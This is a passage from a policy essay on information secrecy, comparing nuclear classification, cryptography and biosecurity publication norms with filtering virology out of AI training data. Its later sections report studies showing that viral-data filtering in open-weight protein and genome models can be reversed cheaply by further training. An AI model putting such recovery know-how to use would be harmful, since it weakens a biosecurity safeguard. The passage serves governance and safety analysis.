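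The government has seldom had to enforce this rule in court, because people have usually complied. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium when officials asked them to. According to a book review by the Federation of American Scientists, the government last classified privately generated nuclear information in 2001. The review calls the policy "constitutionally questionable".

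The 1946 Act let officials declassify data only if publication would not adversely affect national security. The 1954 Act relaxed that test and allows declassification if there is no "undue risk". Regulations from 1998 go further and require a senior official to declassify information when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Under the same regulations, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information, and must do so personally and in writing.

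### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979, an article on how a hydrogen bomb works tested how far the Act could reach. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. He said all his information came from unclassified sources, and he wanted to show that official secrecy was futile and harmful to public debate. In February the magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy and asked it to check the technical details.

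Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, so the government sued on 8 March. Its central claim, the theory of collated public information, was that it could "impress classification and censorship upon information originating in the public domain" if someone combined the information in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. It also made the narrower argument that the article contained a core of material that nobody had ever published.

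Goodale, a lawyer and executive at the New York Times Company, objected while the case was under way that every invention is a combination of public facts. If the government could own such combinations, he saw no obvious limit to its power. He also argued that the Act's ban on "communicating" Restricted Data did not cover publishing it, because Congress had distinguished between the two words in a similar law on espionage. But he thought the facts were so unfavorable to the press that it might be wiser not to fight the case to the end.

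On 26 March, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked publication of the disputed passages pending a full trial. He held that "communicating" included publishing in a magazine. He also found that the article contained ideas that were vital to the bomb and did not appear in the public literature. Bethe, whose own article the government had cut in 1950, had given evidence of this.

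Warren added that even where the information was public, he had to consider the skill needed to assemble it. Morland had needed to recognise which facts were relevant, ask the right questions and make good guesses. Warren wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of scientists, but that it might help a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys" and build one sooner.

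Warren then compared the consequences of getting the decision wrong. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom, but that could be corrected later, while wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to an irreversible nuclear war. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to settle out of court, and suggested that genetic engineering might one day cause a similar dispute.

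### The secret gets out

The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the information was already public. Its lawyers had learned that two government reports on hydrogen bombs, which officials had declassified by mistake, had been on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, for years. The government conceded that one of the reports contained all the ideas it was trying to protect. The magazine also presented newspaper, magazine and encyclopedia articles that described some of those ideas.

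In June, Warren rejected both arguments in his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He held that an official error did not put the reports into the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign agent had read them. He thought the press articles were too vague and speculative to count, because mentioning many ideas that may or may not matter is quite different from accurately describing the ones that do.

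Warren asked whether the government had deliberately released the information and whether a reader could rely on it. This is a much narrower notion of the public domain than the everyday one or the one in export-control law. Under either of those, the two reports would normally count as public while they were on the open shelves.

The lawsuit led other people to spread the information. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at another government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then described the bomb in a letter to another senator. According to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, a newspaper in Madison,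 Wisconsin, published Hansen's letter in full on 16 September.

The government dropped its case the next day, saying that publication had made it moot, or pointless to decide. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) on 1 October without ruling on the merits, and Morland's article appeared in November.

Since then, only India and North Korea have joined the countries that say they have tested a hydrogen bomb, and both had large state weapons programmes. The rapid spread that officials feared did not follow. The article might still have done harm by saving some country time without anyone outside finding out. But Bostrom's warning about suppression fits the case well, since readers around the world learned from the lawsuit that a little-known magazine had got the physics right.

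### Does the theory fit a language model?

*Progressive* is weak legal support for the theory of collated public information. One trial judge, Warren, accepted the theory in a temporary order, and no higher court reviewed his reasoning. He also relied on his finding that some of the article's ideas were new to the public, so he did not decide whether the government could suppress an article whose ideas were all already in print. He did not strike down the Atomic Energy Act, so the government could bring a similar case today.

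Warren's point about skill applies more strongly to a language model than to Morland's article, because a capable model can supply that skill to anyone who asks. It can keep answering questions until the user understands, which an article can't do. A government lawyer who wanted to restrict a model trained entirely on public text could reuse much of Warren's reasoning.

But Warren had a finished manuscript to compare with the published literature, whereas a model's answers vary with the question and sometimes from one attempt to the next. A court would need experts to test the model and judge whether its answers were accurate. Mostly wrong answers would look more like the speculative press articles that Warren thought harmless, but if the answers were right, the government might be reluctant to confirm it in open court.

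The theory also gives little reason to remove individual papers from training data, because its premise is that each source is harmless and the danger comes from combining them. It fits limits on what a model may answer, or on who may ask, better than it fits a filter. A filter that looked for the secret itself might find nothing to remove, as in the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, where the training data never named the city. To prevent that kind of inference, a government would have to suppress papers that it admits are harmless on their own.

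Goodale's objection is also stronger for models, because they combine public facts in almost every answer. The theory needs some limit, and in 1979 the limit came from a law about one kind of weapon. In 2002, Quist described the two Atomic Energy Acts as the only US statutes to have set up a programme for restricting information. They do not cover virology or computer security, but they could cover an accurate nuclear weapon design worked out by a model, since the definition includes "all data" and does not mention who or what produced it. It is an open question whether the company running the model would then have "communicated" the design, or had reason to believe that it would cause harm.

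In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) propose the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying research on how to build dangerous AI. They accept that such a scheme would be a prior restraint, a government order that stops expression before it happens, and that US courts presume such orders unconstitutional.

### Rules that protect published research

Outside nuclear weapons, American policy has mostly favoured openness. By the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences study found that a good deal of technology had leaked, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

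President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, the products of such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government must classify it. Agencies must consider whether classification is needed before they award a grant, and they may restrict unclassified work only where a statute provides for it.

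Under this rule, the government must either classify a project and accept the burdens of doing so, or leave the researchers free to publish. It can't quietly ask for cuts to unclassified work. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985) welcomed the directive as a milestone in a dispute that began in 1976. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its covering memorandum left a loophole. The directive's exception for statutes certainly leaves the Atomic Energy Act in force. Later administrations kept the policy, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, the Defense Department told its staff in 2010 that classification was the only appropriate control.

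President Obama's 2009 order on classification barred agencies from classifying basic scientific research that was not clearly related to national security. It also restricted reclassifying information after an authorised release. One condition was that the agency could reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. That would be close to impossible for a paper that thousands of people have downloaded.

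Export controls similarly exclude published information and, generally, the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. According to COGR (2001), an association of research universities, the aim is to keep participation in such research, and access to its results, unrestricted. Without these exclusions, a professor might need a licence to discuss a result with a foreign student, because the rules can treat telling a foreigner about controlled technology as an export.

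These rules make it hard for the US government to argue that a published virology paper is secret. They don't give an AI developer any duty to train on it, since Directive 189 restrains only federal agencies. They also may not cover everything a model produces, because the export exclusion applies only to information that someone has published or is about to publish. If a model combines published facts into a new technical method for one customer, it isn't clear that the method counts as published. Export law may therefore raise its own version of the question in *Progressive*.

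### Cryptography in the 1970s

The government tried to extend secrecy to academic work on cryptography, the science of codes, and largely gave up. Until the 1970s, intelligence agencies did most of the work in the field. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon found a practical way to do it.

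In 1977, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, wrote to a professional society of engineers. He warned that discussing cryptography at international meetings might break the law on arms exports. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers advised Hellman to present his students' papers himself, since the university could more easily defend a professor. He did, and nobody prosecuted him. The next year, the government imposed a secrecy order on a coding device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but lifted it within months after protests.

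Justice Department lawyers advised in 1978 that it would be unconstitutional to use the arms rules to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas about cryptography. The NSA then settled for a voluntary system, under which researchers could send it their papers before publication and were free to ignore its comments. The dispute then moved to software and reached the courts in the 1990s.

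The earlier secrecy had achieved less than the NSA might have hoped. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had secretly developed public-key cryptography by the mid-1970s, but outsiders reinvented it within a few years. Publication also brought large benefits, because these methods now protect online payments and private messages. Unlike nuclear weapons designs, they are useful to almost everyone, and outside experts make them safer by looking for flaws. Virology seems to fall somewhere between cryptography and nuclear weapons design.

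### What physicists could learn from a library

In the 1960s, the US government tested how easily another country, the "Nth" to acquire nuclear weapons, could design one without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the test, known as the Nth Country Experiment. In 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked two young physicists with recent doctorates to design a credible weapon using only unclassified sources. A third physicist joined the following year, and one of the original two left in 1966.

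The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised. The experiment ended in 1967, after about three years' work in total. The conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

Historians disagree about how much this proves. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that the government has blacked out most of the laboratory's evaluation of the design. The remaining parts suggest that the physicists were overconfident. The only evidence he found that the design would have worked was one participant's memory of a remark by a senior colleague. Documents released since then include an official's statement that the experiment succeeded and a State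 Department notice that calls the design workable. They strengthen the case for success, but the technical evaluation that could settle the question is still secret.

When officials asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, the editor of the laboratory's report suggested that they would not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The experiment therefore does not show that anyone with access to a library could have done the same. The three also produced only a design on paper, and a country would still have had to obtain the nuclear material and build the weapon. They contributed the ability to find the right publications and understand them, which a language model might now do for someone less able.

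The US government still treats that part as sensitive. When the Department of Energy released the reports, it removed the list of publications the physicists had used, although every item on it was unclassified. A list of public sources can save a reader years of searching, which fits Bostrom's account of attention hazards.

### What secrecy delayed and what it cost

It is hard to say how much nuclear secrecy has slowed the spread of weapons. Mark and Scher note that nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no private group is widely reported to have one. They suggest that Restricted Data may have helped indirectly. But a would-be bomb-maker also needs special nuclear material, and the National Security Archive calls access to it the most significant barrier. Governments have guarded both the material and the information, so the historical record can't show how much each measure contributed.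 Secrecy about biology would get less help from controls on materials, because many of the materials are common in ordinary laboratories.

The harms of secrecy are easier to document. During the war, managers told workers only what they needed to know. Quist reports that this significantly delayed the bomb project at least once and allegedly almost caused a nuclear accident at a uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. An AI model could cause a smaller version of the same problem if it failed to warn a student about a laboratory danger because its developer had removed the relevant text from its training data.

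Information also tends to stay secret after the reasons for secrecy are gone. Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy from 1993 to 1997, released a complete list of American nuclear tests, figures for the country's stocks of weapons material and most of the classified research on one approach to fusion power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' review, a newspaper columnist compared her first announcement to the attack on Pearl Harbor. Her successors released much less. The review also notes that environmentalists had wanted information about pollution and historians had wanted information about the past, while some classified data interested nobody.

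An AI developer's filter could outlast its purpose in the same way. If a company keeps using an old list of forbidden subjects, its newer models will still lack knowledge that may no longer be dangerous, and users who don't know about the list can't ask for a review. The Atomic Energy Act at least requires the government to continuously review Restricted Data and release what it can without undue risk. No comparable rule applies to a company that voluntarily filters its training data.

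## How biologists decide what to publish

Biologists have rarely tried to keep their results secret the way nuclear physicists did. When they feared that their work was dangerous, they mostly restricted the experiments and left the findings open. A developer who filters out biology papers is therefore withholding work that its authors, a journal and often a government funder chose to release.

### From Asilomar to the Fink report

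In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) in three leading journals. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, they called for a voluntary pause on two types of experiment and for a meeting to discuss the risks. They mainly feared that altered microbes would accidentally escape from a laboratory.

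The meeting was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes its purpose as finding ways to deal with "potential biohazards". Almost all participants agreed that every experiment needed suitable containment, which could be physical, such as a sealed room, or biological, such as a microbe too weak to survive outdoors. *Trust in Science* notes that the meeting refined and partly lifted the pause. Scientists remained free to publish their results.

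The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, soon turned these principles into guidelines. They are still in force, although NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards.

Openness does little to increase the risk of accidents, and it lets laboratories learn from each other's mistakes. But a paper may help someone carry out a deliberate attack. Concern about such attacks grew after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001. In February 2003, a group of editors and scientists published a joint statement in *Science*, *Nature* and other journals. They insisted that papers must contain enough detail for others to repeat the work. But they accepted that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper would do more harm than good, in which case the authors should change it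 or the journal should not publish it. They left each journal to design its own review and didn't define how much harm was too much.

A committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed a fuller system in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that informed scientists should discuss before anyone carried them out or published them in full. Broadly, each would defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resist useful drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, let it infect new species, help it escape detection or help someone turn it into a weapon. Local biosafety committees would review experiments first, and scientists and journals would keep control of publication. At the committee's suggestion, the government set up an expert panel, the National Science Advisory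 Board for Biosecurity.

The Fink categories describe what an experiment would achieve, whereas the filters developers have tested so far mostly detect topics. A survey of how often a drug fails in hospitals may share most of its vocabulary with an experiment designed to make the drug fail, but only the experiment falls into a Fink category.

### The dispute over two bird flu papers

The advisory board faced its hardest case in 2011. H5N1, a bird flu virus, rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had made versions that could spread between mammals, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic, and NIH had helped fund both projects.

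Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Peer reviewers for both journals assessed the papers' scientific quality, and the US government asked the advisory board to assess their security risks. By then the experiments were over, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference.

In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals print the main conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. It had never asked for such cuts before. The board could only advise, so the authors and editors still made the decision. The journals agreed to wait, but the editor of *Science* wanted the government to produce a plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them. In January 2012, leading flu researchers also paused this kind of experiment, and the pause lasted a year.

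The plan for vetted readers would have required someone to decide who qualified, in many countries, and then stop all those people from passing on a file. Health officials in places where H5N1 was circulating had a strong claim to see the details, and some of those countries had supplied the virus samples that flu research depends on. In February, the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly flu specialists, to discuss the papers. They concluded nobody could build such a system quickly enough and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

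American law also made the plan harder. Because the papers were unclassified, a freedom-of-information request might have forced an agency to release its copy. Under export law, printing a paper in full would exempt all of it from the controls, but sending the withheld details only to chosen foreigners might require licences. The Dutch government did require Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, and granted it in April.

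Vetted access can work when people plan for it early. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes All of Us, an NIH programme that holds health and genetic data from volunteers. More than 1,000 institutions have signed contracts accepting responsibility for their researchers, who must take training, pass an exam and agree to a code of conduct. Researchers analyse the data on the programme's own system and may not take individual records out of it. In the flu dispute, there were no contracts, and authors, reviewers and officials already had copies of the manuscripts.

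The board met again in late March 2012, when it heard from both scientists, read revised versions of the papers and received a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. It found that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and it had seen new evidence that the details could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. It also noted that preparing for a flu pandemic depends on countries sharing information freely. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

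The reversal doesn't prove that the first recommendation was wrong. Once the plan for vetted readers had failed, the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing useful, so some members may have supported full publication only as the lesser evil. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that the choice of speakers had favoured publication. But the procedure had strengths, and nobody whose paper a training filter removes gets a hearing like it. Experts read the actual papers, the authors could answer them, and the board changed its advice within about three months when it learned more.

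### US policy from 2024 to late 2026

The dispute had shown how few good options remain once an experiment is finished, so the US government moved its review earlier. In March 2012, it told agencies to look for dual-use risks in the research they fund, and it added policies in 2014 and 2017. In May 2024, it combined them into one. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) explains that the policy had one category for dual-use research of concern and another for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Researchers would first assess their own projects, and their institutions would need a review committee.

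The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus. He thought it was much clearer than the old rules but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he was disappointed by how little the public would learn about the risky projects.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. In June, NIH announced that it would end its support for such work in countries of concern or with weak oversight, and suspend its support for the rest. The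 White House missed its September deadline by more than ten months.

The replacement finally came out in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes and could also have serious consequences for society. Recreating an extinct pathogen is one addition to the Fink categories, but most of the seven outcomes follow them closely. In 2004, the Fink committee wanted scientists to discuss such experiments before doing them, whereas the government now refuses to fund them.

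If a project only might lead to one of these outcomes, a new independent body reviews it first, normally within 90 days. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The body must publish a yearly account of its recommendations, without sensitive details, which partly addresses Lipsitch's complaint.

The policy is much less strict about publication. Journals "should consider" setting up extra review for papers on potentially dangerous work, but they don't have to. There is no procedure for withdrawing papers already in print. But the government now counts an information hazard among the possible harms of a project, and funding agencies can make limits on sharing information a condition of a grant. Such conditions are hard to reconcile with Directive 189, President Reagan's rule that agencies should generally either classify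 research or leave it unrestricted.

The policy still permits purely computational research, including the use of software to design new organisms, unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. It therefore gives AI developers no reason to leave virology out of a model. In September 2026, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out that no US policy requires developers to test their models for such risks (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The White House has promised only to convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

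By late 2026, researchers still didn't know exactly how the new rules would work. Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue detailed guidance. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still listed NIH's guidance as pending and the affected projects as suspended. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, there are 40 such projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics think tuberculosis is a poor target for these rules because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

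CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that even Lipsitch thought the outcome could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". If specialists can't tell which experiments a category covers, a classifier that applies similar categories to millions of documents is likely to make many mistakes.

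### Applying the same rules to a training corpus

Over half a century of these disputes, biologists and their funders have come to prefer reviewing research before it starts. The equivalent for a language model is review before pretraining, but there is far more material to review. The flu board spent months on two papers. O'Brien and colleagues' word list flagged roughly 35 million documents, which would take one person nearly 300 working years to read at a minute each. The 24,453 proxy papers that Li and colleagues collected would take about 12 working years at an hour each, which a team of specialists could manage. A developer could therefore have experts review the research papers it most wants to exclude and use a program to sort the rest of the web.

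Editors also presume that a sound paper should be published, so anyone who wants to restrict it has to give a reason. O'Brien and colleagues' filter, with its threshold of about 1%, came close to reversing that presumption. A developer could fairly reply that leaving a paper out of a model needs less justification than keeping it out of a journal, since people can still read it. That would justify a lower standard of proof, but hardly one so low that most of the removed documents are probably harmless.

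The stricter American rules on experiments don't help the developer. A laboratory that makes a virus more dangerous can cause an outbreak by accident, even if nobody reads about the work. Training a model on a virology paper creates no virus, so any harm depends on what a user does later. This difference largely explains why biologists have regulated experiments more tightly than publications.

The value of a finding for defence counted heavily in the flu decision, but a filter that scores text only by its resemblance to hazardous material does not account for it. A health official who asks a filtered model whether a change in a local flu virus is worrying may get a poor answer, although the board backed publication partly to help such officials. A company could avoid this problem by using the separate database that EleutherAI suggests for closed models. It would still have to decide who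 qualifies for access, but would not face the worst problems of the 2012 plan. The database would stay on the company's own machines, as in All of Us. Because the papers are already public, a leak would reveal nothing new, and sharing them with foreigners would not normally require an export licence.

The practice of leaving published papers alone is harder to apply to AI. Journals retract papers for errors or fraud, but they don't normally withdraw a sound paper because it is dangerous, and nobody recalled the two flu papers. One reason is that recall doesn't work once copies have spread, but this reason is weaker for AI because developers assemble a corpus for each new model and can leave a paper out every time. Another reason is that scientists need a complete record to check and build on. Filtering papers out of training data leaves that record intact for people who read the papers themselves,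 but not for the growing number who rely on a model to find and explain them.

A subject filter of this kind would very probably remove both flu papers. A board of scientists and security experts had cleared them after reading them closely, hearing from their authors and seeing secret intelligence, so the developer would need a reason for withholding them that the board didn't consider.

### Old findings and new readers

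One reason to doubt that these norms apply to training data is that they were made for new findings. When the flu board met, it could still weigh publishing the details for everyone against limiting them to a few people. A developer deciding whether to withhold a ten-year-old paper from a model doesn't have that choice, because the paper is in print, other scientists have built on it, and its most dangerous readers may have had it for years. On this view, biologists had their chance to object before publication, and a developer should not reopen the question.

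The National Academies also argue that nobody can reliably identify in advance which biological data would let a model make dangerous predictions, so a developer would have to exclude large areas of biology and would hinder useful research. They were discussing models trained on data such as genetic sequences, and it is probably easier to judge what a written paper explains than what a model might infer from a sequence. Still, the tuberculosis projects show how much a broad category can cover even when people apply it by hand.

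A model can change how usable an old finding is, so a security review can go out of date even if the paper hasn't changed. The board judged in 2012 that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that judgment depended partly on who could understand and apply them at the time. Most of the novices in the laboratory trial, for example, couldn't find or use methods that were already online. If a model could reliably help novices find and use such methods, a paper that was safe to publish for specialists might no longer be safe to explain to everyone.

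This reply gives a developer the new reason it needs, but that reason mainly supports reviewing models, not searching old journals for papers to remove. The model is new, and unlike a corpus of millions of documents, it has a developer who can answer questions and a release that someone can delay. Reviewers could test a modular model like that of Roland and colleagues with its virology module on and off, and compare both versions with what a person can do using the internet alone. If the module gave novices substantial help with one of the dangers on Fink's list, the developer would have grounds to withhold the papers responsible, at least from users it hadn't checked. If the module made little difference, the two flu papers could stay in. For an open-weight model, this review has to come before release.

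## Restricting pathogen data before biological models are trained

Biologists also use AI models that learn from proteins and genomes instead of text. Some developers have left viruses out of these models' training data, much as others have filtered virology papers out of text. Because people can cheaply reverse such omissions, some researchers now want to control new virus data before any developer can train on it.

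### How these models differ from chatbots

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write it as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 common amino acids. They write genomes the same way, using four letters. To train a protein model such as ESM-2, a developer hides some of the letters in millions of known proteins and adjusts the model's weights so that it fills the gaps more accurately. A genome model such as Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word.

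Evolution tends to eliminate proteins that don't work, so a model that predicts the letters well has also learned some of the rules that working proteins follow. A biologist can use it to estimate whether a mutation would damage a protein, or which distant parts of the chain touch when it folds. These estimates help people design medicines and vaccines. But *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) points out that a tool that helps vaccine designers by predicting how readily a new virus spreads could also help someone design a worse variant.

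These models return letters and scores, not instructions, so a novice would get little from them. The people they could help most already know some biology and programming, and resemble the scientists in Anthropic's misuse cases more than the students in the novice trial.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its post *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that biological models are much smaller than leading chatbots and that developers typically release their weights. Refusals and output filters offer little protection once the weights are public, so leaving data out of training is the main way to withhold knowledge. AISI notes that developers have sometimes justified an open release by pointing to the data they filtered out.

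### What the developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left out

The company EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 as an online service and has released a smaller version, ESM3-open, for anyone to download. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers as saying that they removed from the open version's training data all sequences found only in viruses, and any sequences, viral or not, from the US government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. The developers also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

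The non-profit Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2 on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. They left out every virus that infects eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) because they did not want an open model to spread "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". The exclusion goes well beyond that aim, since it also covers viruses that infect only crops or insects.

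Filtering sequence data is more precise than filtering text. Public databases record which organism a sequence came from, so a developer can remove a group of viruses by name, without using a classifier to predict what a document is about.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that excluding virus data from training noticeably lowered ESM3's scores on virus tests, and that Evo 2 was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people. Black and colleagues note that limiting what a model can do with viruses may also hold back legitimate work on vaccine design, which matters most during an epidemic.

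But no public version of Evo 2 was trained with the excluded viruses, so nobody can say how much of the model's weakness comes from the filter and how much from the difficulty of the task.

### What filtering removed from ESM-2

In October 2026, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and several partners published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. In a controlled comparison, they trained ESM-2 models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the database. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect people, about 0.11%.

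In one test, the models ranked mutations by how much damage they would do, and the researchers compared each ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows how much the correlation rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| Proteins tested | Unfiltered models | Models trained without viral proteins |
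|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other | about +0.23 | about +0.23 |

The filtered models therefore got about 36% of the benefit of greater size on viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%) and nearly all of it on other proteins. In the test of predicting which parts of a protein touch, the largest filtered model did worse on viral proteins and slightly better on the rest. Few of the text filters described earlier were this selective.

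Most of the loss, however, came from the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. It was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the largest filtered model ranked mutations less well. Scores for the influenza family hardly changed, although the filter had removed influenza too. Filtering probably hurt performance most on retroviruses because the unfiltered model was best at them. ESM-2 is weaker on viruses than some other protein models, and filtering might cause a larger drop in a better one.

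In the 650-million-parameter model, the narrowest filter removed about a fortieth as much data as the broadest but had nearly two-thirds of its average effect. When the researchers left out only some virus families, the loss of performance was largely confined to those families. A developer worried about human viruses may therefore have little reason to also remove data on crop and insect viruses.

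### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The researchers then trained the filtered models further and measured how much computing it took to match the unfiltered ones. The largest model needed 12 to 20 hours on one high-end AI chip, costing $47 to $79. At the same rates, the model with 650 million parameters cost about $14 to retrain, and the one with 150 million cost just over $1. Cost rose with size, so a far larger model might be much harder to restore. The retrained models did very slightly worse on other proteins.

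These costs leave out the work of finding the data, which O'Brien and colleagues expected to be the harder part for language models. The Institute's researchers put the computing for the longest retraining in that experiment at about $50. Protein data is easier to find because most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases, and the labels that let a developer filter them precisely also help others find them.

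Two earlier groups tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 itself. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval. After less than an hour of further training on a single chip, the model predicted excluded viral sequences about as well as harmless sequences it had already learned from.

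Wei, Siegel and Henderson also found, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, that the unmodified Evo 2 model's activations contained some information about how mutations affect viruses. They conclude that the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone", which seems too strong. The correlation with laboratory results was only about 0.2, which they call far too low for reliable misuse. They also compared Evo 2 with an unfiltered ESM-2 model, a weak baseline for viruses, rather than with an unfiltered Evo 2. Viruses depend on the cells they infect, so a model trained on other organisms would probably learn a little about them anyway.

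Black and colleagues found a smaller recovery when they tested whether Evo 2 could identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape the immune system. That virus was not in the model's original training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original model did no better than guessing. Further training on other human viruses raised its score to 0.59, but an existing tool built for the purpose scored 0.8. On this task, at least, the filter denied little capability to anyone who could use the specialised tool. The researchers withheld some details of their method and did not publish their code.

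None of these studies shows that a restored model could help someone cause harm. They measure how well models make predictions about viruses, and the Institute's researchers say nobody yet has a test that connects such scores to biological risk. But the results weaken filtering as a justification for open release. The filter limits people who use the model as released, while anyone with the skill to retrain it can undo the omission for less than the price of a laboratory textbook. A vaccine laboratory can do the same, so the filter doesn't hinder skilled, honest users much either.

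The Institute's researchers suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. Their results give some support to controls on data, because the models could not predict a virus family's proteins well without examples from that family.

### A five-level scheme for new data

Fifty years after the first Asilomar meeting, an anniversary conference discussed the results that the original had left unrestricted. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers afterwards endorsed an appeal to prevent the misuse of AI in biology. The appeal supported controls on data, and the group has since proposed a way to design them.

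The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | New data covered, in general terms | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the vast majority of biological data | anyone |
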